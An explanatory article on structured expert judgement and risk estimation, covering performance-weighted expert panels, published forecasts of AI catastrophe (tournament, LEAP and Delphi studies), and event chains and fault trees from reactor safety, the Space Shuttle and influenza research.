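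All these comparisons were in-sample, meaning the analysts tested the weights on the questions they had used to set them. Experts chosen for their scores on a set of questions will look good on those questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi therefore ran an out-of-sample test on 49 later studies. They set the weights with about 80% of each study's seed questions and scored the result on the rest. For a study with ten questions, they tried all 45 ways of choosing eight and averaged the scores.

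Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, and their combined score was typically 1.63 times as high. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would have a probability of about 1.8 in 10 million. Performance weights scored higher because their distributions were narrower, even though they were less accurate, with a mean accuracy score of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. Someone budgeting for repairs may welcome the narrower range, but someone worried about the worst case may reasonably prefer the wider one.

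The way experts are weighted can change the result a great deal. Six experts estimated how many deaths the smoke from burning oil wells had caused in Kuwait after the 1991 Gulf War, and their best estimates were 13, 32, 54, 110, 164 and 2,874. Weighting the experts equally gave 82 deaths, with a 90% interval from 18 to 400. Weighting them by performance gave 35, with a 90% interval from 16 to 54, which excludes four of the six best estimates. Kuwait used the study in a claim for reparations, but the United Nations commission rejected the evidence as "not actual data".

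Cooke and colleagues also tested the assumption behind equal weighting that differences between experts' scores are mostly luck. They randomly shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times to create imaginary experts with no lasting differences in ability. If luck explained the scores, the real panel's average accuracy should exceed that of 95% of its shuffled versions in about 2.5 of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. Some experts really are better than others at judging uncertainty, although Cooke and colleagues estimate that the differences could still be luck in about a fifth of the panels.

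### Too few questions, and too much weight on one person

Many panels answer only eight to ten seed questions, too few to detect poor calibration reliably. Under the formula for D, an expert whose 90% intervals miss four of ten true values still scores 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05, if two of the misses are on each side. Hanea and Nane also show that the chi-squared distribution is a poor approximation with ten questions, and they recommend at least 15.

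Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical answers to ten questions, except that one got four medians exactly right. That expert scored 0.39 for calibration and the other 0.83, because the classical model counts a true value equal to the median as falling in the lower interval. Hanea and Nane conclude that differences between reasonably good scores mean little, and that analysts should use the score mainly to separate good calibration from bad. But the classical model makes weights proportional to these scores, so the expert with the four exact medians would get about half as much weight as the other.

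Short tests are more worrying when one person gets all the weight, as happened in a third of the panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed. Two of those panels came from Montserrat. In the larger one, the fully optimised version of the model would have given all the weight to one of 77 people based on five questions. The scientists on the island didn't use that version. Even without a cutoff, the highest weight was 48,000 times the lowest. Aspinall found that calculating the scores as if there had been a third as many questions cut the ratio to 27, which the people involved found easier to accept. In a British study of dam safety, he and a colleague required at least six of the eleven experts to keep some weight, and most of the results changed little.

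Cooke and Goossens reply that an expert with zero weight is not worthless. Other experts have already supplied the same knowledge, and the whole panel's answers, including that expert's, set the range over which the model spreads its probabilities. Hanea and Nane describe a panel on melting ice sheets in which only two experts had any weight. Removing a third expert, whose weight was zero, lowered the combination's accuracy from 0.7 to 0.3. This supports Cooke and Goossens's point, but it also means the score can depend heavily on who else was invited.

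The out-of-sample test provides a better reply. In studies where performance weighting had chosen a single expert, its combined score was typically twice that of equal weights, compared with 1.4 times in the other studies. Relying on one very good expert therefore seems to work on average, but it is less clear that the weighting picks the right expert in a given panel. For a 2018 study of sea-level rise with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights 560 times, leaving out a different set of three questions each time. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that their test supports the method in general and not any particular set of weights.

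Critics have also questioned the statistical accuracy score because it depends on which interval a true value falls into, not on how far the value lies from the expert's best estimate. In *Metrics for expert judgement in volcanic hazard assessment*, Flandoli, Giorgi and colleagues (2009) proposed a rival score that gives more credit to experts whose medians are close to the truth, and tried it on the hazards at Vesuvius and Campi Flegrei. In a Dutch study of office rents, performance weights scored 0.82 for statistical accuracy and equal weights 0.005, but equal weighting gave medians slightly closer to the actual rents. Cooke avoids scoring by distance because distances depend on the units, so they are hard to add up across questions about deaths, kilometres and dollars.

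In a 2011 article, Flandoli's group used eight questions to set weights for a Vesuvius panel and another eight to test them. Performance weights narrowly beat equal weights, by 0.377 to 0.365. The comparison led to a dispute over the computer code, which Cooke reports optimised the weights incorrectly. The corrected figures are 0.231 for performance weights and 0.380 for equal weights, which reverses the result and counts against Cooke's own method. Eight questions may be too few to set weights, which is one reason he and his colleagues prefer to use 80% of the questions to set weights.

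### Delphi and IDEA

Several other procedures don't weight experts by performance. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s and 1960s, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Early versions asked for a single best estimate. Aspinall grants that such an estimate is quick and easy to obtain, but objects that it gives no idea of the uncertainty, which is usually the reason for consulting experts. He also cites a 1999 review by Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler, who found that having experts interact until they agree seems to work less well than averaging their separate answers.

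The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which Australian researchers developed for questions in ecology and biosecurity, has experts discuss their estimates without requiring them to agree. Each expert first privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and the chance that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. The group then sees everyone's answers without names and discusses the differences with a facilitator, mainly to find misread questions and share evidence. Finally, each expert makes a second private estimate, and the organisers usually average the second estimates with equal weights. Such a discussion could have caught the ambiguous question at Piton de la Fournaise. But a confident speaker can also pull the group towards a wrong answer, which is why both estimates are private.

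Whether equal weighting is suitable depends on the purpose of the elicitation. Cooke and Goossens distinguish a census, which aims to show the range of views among specialists, from rational consensus, in which a group agrees on a scientific method of combining its views before anyone knows the result. For a census, an expert's track record is irrelevant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1997 guidance on earthquake hazards suggests that an outlier on a panel of five might deserve a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5, if that better reflects how rare the opinion is among specialists.

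### Yucca Mountain and questions nobody can score

In 1995 and 1996, ten earth scientists estimated for the US Department of Energy how likely magma was to rise through a planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Small volcanoes have erupted nearby in the past few million years, though none at the site. Each expert built a model of where and how often new ones would form, and the organisers gave all ten models equal weight. The combined yearly probability was about 1.5 in 100 million, with a 90% interval from about 0.05 to 5 in 100 million.

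Federal rules let planners ignore any event with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in 10,000 years, or about 1 in 100 million a year. The panel's average was just above that limit, and its interval extended well above and below it. Observation will not settle whether the true rate is below the limit. By the rule of three, it would take 200 million years without an intrusion to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below even the panel's average.

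The organisers could have scored the experts on related questions. A Japanese study of volcanic and tectonic hazards at possible waste sites scored 21 experts on 16 seed questions. But the classical model tests experts' 5% and 95% values, so even a perfect score shows only that an expert can estimate 1-in-20 chances well. It is weak evidence that the expert can tell 1 in 100 million from 1 in a billion, and the same would be true of experts on AI catastrophe.

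Seed questions also cannot expose a mistake that the whole panel shares. Around 2011, a Canadian research centre asked a panel about XMRV, a virus related to one found in mice, which some laboratories had reported in patients with chronic fatigue syndrome. The experts answered 15 seed questions, and their weighted estimate was that one in 279 Americans carried the virus, within a range from 1 in 12 to 1 in 305,500. They had to give their estimates by completing the phrase "1 in", so they could not answer "none". Other researchers then traced the findings to contaminated laboratory samples, and the journal *Science* retracted the original article. As far as anyone knows, the virus does not infect people.

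## Panel forecasts of AI catastrophe

No AI catastrophes have happened, so most published estimates of their probability come from asking people. Beard and colleagues reviewed attempts to quantify threats to humanity and found that every source on AI relied on subjective opinion, usually a simple average of survey responses. They recommended more structured methods for AI in particular, such as the Delphi method. Researchers have since published results from a four-month forecasting tournament, a monthly panel and a large Delphi study. Their estimates range from a fraction of 1% to 70%, largely because the questions covered different harms over different periods.

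### What each panel asked

In the autumn of 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts ran the best-known simple survey, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The question set no time limit, and respondents did not discuss it with one another. The survey is now mostly of historical interest because it came before most of the AI systems in use today.

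The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had taken place a year earlier, from June to October 2022. Its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments, and they are usually not specialists in the subject. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams that discussed them and wrote up the best arguments on each side. The institute paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

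In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups differed most over AI. Experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

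Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned side, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

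The tournament's experts may not be typical of their fields. Many people in the effective altruism movement worry about human extinction, and about 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute has put new questions to a larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), roughly every month since June 2025. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* lists more than 300 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, plus 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered catastrophes, and the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results.

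In that wave, the median expert gave a 62% chance to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave it 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Another question asked for separate forecasts of a catastrophe, as the tournament defined it, under slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then.

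*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study that recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study divided AI risk into 24 categories, from discrimination and fraud to weapons. For each category within their expertise, participants spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm of similar weight, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

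Participants first assumed that organisations and governments would add no new safeguards against AI risks. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, including 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical and affordable safeguards, these two estimates fell to 12%, but none of the 24 fell below 5%.

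| Panel | Harm | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey of AI researchers | Extinction or permanent loss of human power | No date | 5% |
| Tournament, experts | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity | By 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity | By 2100 | 10% |
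| LEAP experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | 62% |
| Delphi study, no new safeguards | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm | By late 2030 | 10% or more for each of 18 risks |

### From a century to a year

LEAP's figure of 10% by 2100 covers about 74.5 years. If the yearly rate λ were constant, then 1 − exp(−74.5λ) = 0.1, so λ is about 0.0014. That is a 0.14% chance a year, or a return period of about 700 years, which is shorter than the 1,200 years that Rougier and colleagues estimate for a magnitude 7 eruption. The return period is only another way of writing the yearly probability, not a forecast that AI will kill a tenth of humanity every 700 years.

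LEAP's experts do not seem to have had a constant rate in mind. Under rapid progress, their median forecasts were 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Under slow progress, they were 0.08%, 1% and 2%. Treating each set of medians as one person's beliefs gives these average yearly probabilities, each assuming that no catastrophe has happened earlier:

| Period | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
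| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.02% | 0.22% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.05% | 0.21% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.02% | 0.11% |

In the rapid scenario, the yearly risk is about twice as high before 2050 as after it, which a single return period of 700 years does not show. The institute says that rapid progress increases risk roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold.

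### Two forecasts for the next five years

LEAP and the Delphi study both offer a forecast for about 2030, so they can be compared. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that, if such an event happens, it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 15% chance of such an event by 2031. The same calculation gives 17.5% for the superforecasters. Both results are approximate because, as Beard and colleagues point out, multiplying a group's median answers to two questions can give a result far from its median answer to the combined question.

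The Delphi figures seem to imply a much higher risk, even though most of the harms they cover are larger. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion, because they did not ask for the combined probability and think the outcomes are likely to be correlated.

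Correlation between the risks can greatly change the chance of at least one catastrophe. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI proves much harder to control than expected. If it does, each of the 18 risks has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and otherwise none of them does. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 20%, compared with 85% if the risks were independent.

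The categories also overlap, so participants could count one disaster several times. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If competition had led the developer to release the system too early, the same disaster could also count under "competitive dynamics", a category with a 16.6% chance of catastrophe in the study.

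The chance of at least one catastrophe cannot be lower than 21.5%, the chance of one from dangerous capabilities alone, however closely the risks are linked. Dependence between the risks can therefore explain most of the gap between 85% and 15%, but not all of it. LEAP's figure should also be the higher of the two, because its threshold was only 50 deaths.

Part of the remaining gap comes from the other harms that the Delphi study counted. An authoritarian takeover with few deaths would be a catastrophe in that study but might not meet LEAP's threshold. Both use a financial threshold of $100 billion, but LEAP asked about an event, while the Delphi participants judged the harm from each risk over five years, long enough for gradual losses to reach that amount. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and even under slow AI progress, LEAP's median expert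 expects $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. At that pace, losses from 2026 onward would total more than $100 billion by the end of 2029. Only part of that would be due to AI, but a Delphi participant who expected AI to worsen fraud could reasonably put some probability on "catastrophic" without imagining a single disaster.

The two studies also summarise opinions differently, with LEAP reporting the median and Saeri and colleagues the mean. If nine experts say 5% and one says 65%, the median is 5% and the mean is 11%. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so a minority with very high estimates may have raised the averages. Their 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes the uncertainty in the average. The range of opinions is likely to be much wider.

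The two groups of participants also made different assumptions about safeguards. The Delphi figures of 10% or more are for a scenario with no new safeguards, whereas LEAP's forecasters had to predict what governments and companies would do. They expected some action, giving a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. LEAP's 15% falls between the Delphi study's two figures for dangerous capabilities, 12% with practical safeguards and 21.5% without.

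Finally, the Delphi study's design may have pushed its estimates up. Between 34 and 163 participants rated each risk, and they rated only the risks in their own areas, which are probably the ones that worry them most. Splitting AI risk into 24 parts can also raise the total, because people tend to give more probability to a list of specific possibilities than to the category that contains them. Beard and colleagues mention this "unpacking bias" among the known problems with surveys of existential risk.

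Together, these differences are large enough to explain the gap, though nobody has measured how much each contributes. Dependence is probably the most important, because it alone can reduce 85% to little more than 20%. Saeri and colleagues also offer a looser check, reporting that their results are consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". For a risk of 10%, that range runs from 1% to 100%.

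### Scoring the forecasters

Volcanologists can test their experts with questions about volcanoes. Beard and colleagues argue that this approach, the basis of Cooke's classical model, is unsuitable for threats to human survival because nobody can calibrate experts on unprecedented events. Researchers could test experts on shorter-term AI milestones, but Beard and colleagues saw no obvious way to tell how success at predicting those relates to success at long-term predictions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the same difficulty as "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

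The 2022 tournament was an attempt to find such a link. It contained 172 questions, and by mid-2025 the answers to 38 were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes the results. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability they gave to what happened on three AI benchmarks (mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

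| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts may simply have expected technology in general to advance faster, which would explain both results.

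Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant. But the typical participant was no more accurate than either of two simple rules, predicting no change and extrapolating current trends. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the result was still no more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

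The institute then compared each participant's accuracy on these questions with their estimates of the long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. People who forecast the near future well were about as worried about extinction as those who forecast it badly.

This weakens an argument on each side. The superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts on these questions, so their record is a weaker reason to trust their low estimate of AI risk. The experts foresaw more of AI's progress, but that is limited evidence for their higher estimate. The four AI questions all depended on how fast AI models would improve, so they are closer to one test than four. They also concerned what AI can do rather than what harm it will cause, and a person can underestimate the speed of AI progress and still be right that it is unlikely to kill a tenth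 of humanity.

Participants on both sides were about equally accurate on these questions, so weighting them by their scores, as the classical model does, would probably leave the group's estimate of extinction risk about where it was. This does not prove that short-term accuracy is useless as a guide to long-term judgement, which would require knowing who is right about the long term. The measurement was also crude. With 169 people, chance alone can easily move a correlation by 0.15 in either direction, and scores on 38 questions depend a good deal on luck, which makes any real relationship look weaker.

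The tournament also scored participants on how well they predicted one another's forecasts, and the institute found that those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. Some research links this skill to accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether the link holds over decades. A high score may show only that a participant understood what most of the others thought. Participants who worried more about AI also tended to give higher probabilities of catastrophe from nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. This suggests that participants disagreed about AI partly because they disagreed about how fragile the world is.

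One of LEAP's earliest forecasts suggests that experts were still underestimating AI in 2025. In the panel's first three waves, only 23% of the experts predicted that AI would master FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared its Tier 4 saturated in September 2026 (QbitAI, "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!", September 2026).

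More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, but those about catastrophe will provide almost no evidence about which forecasts were better. Saeri and colleagues report that earlier forecasting projects estimated the probability of AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. If no catastrophe happens, the lowest forecast will have given that outcome a probability of 99.99% and the highest 99.65%, so the evidence will favour the lowest by a factor of 1.003.

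LEAP's question about smaller events is a much better test. If one person gives a 15% chance of such an event by 2031 and another gives 85%, then whether or not it happens, one of them will have given the actual outcome almost six times the probability the other did. But a good forecast of an accident with 50 deaths is only weak evidence of skill at forecasting the deaths of 800 million people, for the same reason that ordinary storms are a poor guide to tropical cyclones.

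Scoring also requires strict definitions, which can exclude events close to what forecasters had in mind. On 12 June 2026, two days after LEAP's ninth wave closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the order as a government restriction on the release of an AI system, because Anthropic had already released both models.

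### How wording changes the answers

Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and for extinction caused by AI it was 2%. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample to give their estimates in the form "1 in X". It first showed them ten examples, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

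The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it cannot show which mattered more. People may rarely think of percentages below 1% unless prompted, but examples with very large numbers may equally have encouraged very large answers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) gives a reason to distrust the second format too. It advises against comparing risks in "1 in X" form, because some readers take a larger X to mean a larger risk.

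Neither answer looks like a settled belief. A chance of 1 in 15 million by 2100 corresponds to a return period of more than a billion years, which would be a remarkably confident view for people who had said 5% in the other format. Most people have never tried to quantify this risk, so their answers may depend heavily on how the question is asked.

It is not known whether specialists would change their answers as much. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting on its announcement, guessed that they would not, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, and the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% shows that they were willing to go below 1%. But even a much smaller effect would matter. If the format lowered the experts' answers by a factor of only 100, their estimate of the chance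 that AI causes extinction would fall from 3% to 0.03%.

Surveys of AI researchers have found smaller effects of wording. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked some questions about the year by which an event would have a given probability, and others about its probability by a given year. The two forms are logically equivalent, but respondents' answers differed on every forecasting question, and the paper averaged them. The 2023 survey asked some respondents about the chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a similar loss of power. Their median was 10%, compared with 5% for AI advances in general, even though losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome.

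LEAP had a different problem, which came from trying to make a vague question scorable. In 2025 it described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of its panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each description fitted best. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025) pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not the probability of rapid progress.

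The probability an expert gives a scenario can differ considerably from the share of the panel they expect to choose it. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it does not. The expected share is then 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 20% = 37.5%. Some panellists probably answered the simpler question of how likely each scenario was anyway, and at least one superforecaster admitted doing so. The institute corrected its report, but the correction cannot show which question each person answered.

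## Event chains, fault trees and near misses

In 1957 no commercial reactor had had a major accident, so the US Atomic Energy Commission, facing the same problem as today's AI panels, polled experts. They put the chance of an accident that could kill 3,400 people at about one in a million for each year a reactor ran. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission admitted that nobody knew the true figure or ever would.

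Engineers later found an alternative to asking for a single number. They divide the accident into steps, estimate the probability of each step from records of how often equipment and people fail, and multiply. The steps form an event chain. With three of them, A, B and C,

P(accident) = P(A) × P(B, if A has happened) × P(C, if A and B have happened)

A component's chance of failing depends on the conditions at the time. A backup pump that fails in one test out of 100 may fail far more often during an earthquake that has broken the main pump.

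### "And", "or" and shared causes

The *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1975, combined event trees with fault trees. Its event trees, like those used for Montserrat, branch from a first event. In a reactor, that event is a failure such as a burst cooling pipe, and the branches depend on whether each safety system then works. Fault trees supply the probabilities for those branches. A fault tree starts with the failure of a whole system and works backwards to the pump faults, valve faults and operator errors that could cause it. Engineers can then estimate how often a system fails, even if it never has, from failures of similar parts elsewhere.

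Fault trees join failures with "and" and "or". Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, each of which fails once in 100 uses. If one pump is enough to cool the reactor, cooling fails only if the first and the second fail. If the reactor needs both, cooling fails if the first or the second fails, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99², or about 2%.

In the "and" case, the chance that both pumps fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, provided they fail independently. If a tenth of each pump's failures instead come from a shared cause, such as a flood in the room where both stand, that cause disables both pumps once in 1,000 uses. Each pump still fails once in 100 uses, but both fail together about once in 925.

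| Pumps, any one of which is enough | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |

A third pump makes the system 100 times safer in the first column but only 8% safer in the second. Testing the pumps one at a time would not show which column applies, because each pump would fail once in 100 tests either way. To find the shared cause, an engineer has to think of it or test the pumps together thousands of times.

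Beard and colleagues report that researchers have used fault trees to study nuclear war and AI safety. They prefer Bayesian networks, in which a table gives each event's probability for every combination of the events that influence it. A network can represent the flood directly, but somebody still has to supply those probabilities.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study, which took 60 people three years. They estimated the chance of a reactor's core overheating and melting at one in 20,000 per reactor-year. For the 100 reactors they expected in the United States by about 1980, that meant a one in 200 chance of a core melt each year.

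American reactors of the same type had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. By the rule of three, this implied only that the melt rate was below about one in 67 per reactor-year. Rasmussen used event trees and fault trees to reach an estimate 300 times lower than this bound.

His team then combined possible releases of radioactivity with weather records and census data. They concluded that the chance of an accident killing at least 1,000 people was one in a million a year for all 100 reactors together, the same as the chance of a meteorite doing so. That comparison counted only deaths soon after the accident, not later ones from cancer. The worst accident they considered would kill 3,300 people and had a chance of about one in a billion per reactor-year. The experts of 1957 had thought that an accident with a similar death toll was 1,000 times more likely.

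The team put the uncertainty in its probabilities at a factor of five in either direction. It also conceded that it could not prove it had included every important sequence of failures, and leaving one out can only make the total probability too low.

Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC asked a committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) reported the results in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. According to the NRC's summary, the committee could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that the study had "greatly" understated their uncertainty. In a television interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

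The power industry's research institute disagreed about the direction of the error, arguing in its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study's results were most likely quite pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

The NRC disowned the study's executive summary and told its staff to use the method with caution. Two months later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water through a stuck valve. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the core melted. NRC historian Tom Wellock writes in *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) that the accident rescued the method. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator error as significant causes of core melts, while the public had mostly argued about the size of the final number. Wellock thinks the method improved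 once its users stopped trying to prove reactors were safe and used it to find weaknesses.

### How often reactor cores have melted

American reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by the time of the accident. If the rate was one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one by then was about 2%. At the top of the study's uncertainty range, one in 4,000, the chance was about 10%.

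American reactors have now run for about 5,000 reactor-years, still with one core melt at a commercial water-cooled reactor. Rasmussen's rate gives a 22% chance of at least one in that time, so the record is consistent with his estimate. But a single event is compatible with any rate from about one in 900 to one in 200,000 per reactor-year, so half a century of operation has done little to narrow the study's range.

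The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, long enough to expect one core melt at Rasmussen's rate. The three best-known accidents destroyed five cores, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. If the expected number is one, the chance of five or more is 0.4%, so the estimate looks clearly wrong.

That calculation treats the three Fukushima reactors as independent, but one tsunami knocked out the cooling of all three. Counting accidents instead of reactors gives three, and the chance of three or more is 8%. Rasmussen's team did not study Chernobyl's design, and leaving that accident out gives two, with a 26% chance of two or more. The worldwide record therefore suggests that the estimate was somewhat low, but the strength of this evidence depends on what an analyst counts as one event and which reactors belong in the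 comparison.

### The Space Shuttle

For the Space Shuttle, it is clearer which of two competing estimates was better. As Price (2023) recounts in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, NASA managers told the commission investigating the 1986 loss of *Challenger* that they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about one in 100 launches.

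Space Shuttle managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing the vehicle on each flight, which would mean one expected loss in 274 years of daily launches. Two Shuttles were lost in 135 flights, one in 1986 and one in 2003. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights was 39% if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was right, and about one in a million if the risk was what the managers aimed for.

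*Challenger* also shows how a shared cause can defeat a backup. Each joint in its booster rockets had two rubber seals, called O-rings, the second in case the first failed, but cold weather stiffened both. Six months before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the boosters, had warned of a catastrophic seal failure. On the eve of the launch they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly, but their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them.

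### One model, two pandemic risks

Laboratory research on influenza has produced the most extreme disagreement over an event chain. Around 2011, Ron Fouchier and his colleagues at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Critics feared that such a virus could escape and start a pandemic. In 2014 the US government paused new funding for similar experiments.

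Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the risk with a chain of two steps. For the first, a worker catching the virus, they used American records from 2004 to 2010, which showed four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, in 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2% per laboratory-year. For the second, the infection spreading out of control, they took a range of 5% to 60% from simulations and simple models. Multiplying gave a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. (They put the possible death toll at 2 million to 1.4 billion, although their stated inputs give 17 million to 1.6 billion.)

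Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), using the same two steps and accident records. He concluded that his laboratory would cause an infection that spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. Eight adjustments, multiplied together, make his estimate about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's.

| Fouchier's adjustment | Reduction in risk |
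|---|---|
| Ten people with access, instead of about 34 in an average laboratory | 3.4 times |
| Count only infections with viruses, of which there were none | 4 times |
| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 times |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 times |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 times |
| Vaccinated and treated staff shed less virus | 100 times |
| Quarantine after any exposure | 100 times |
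| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 times |

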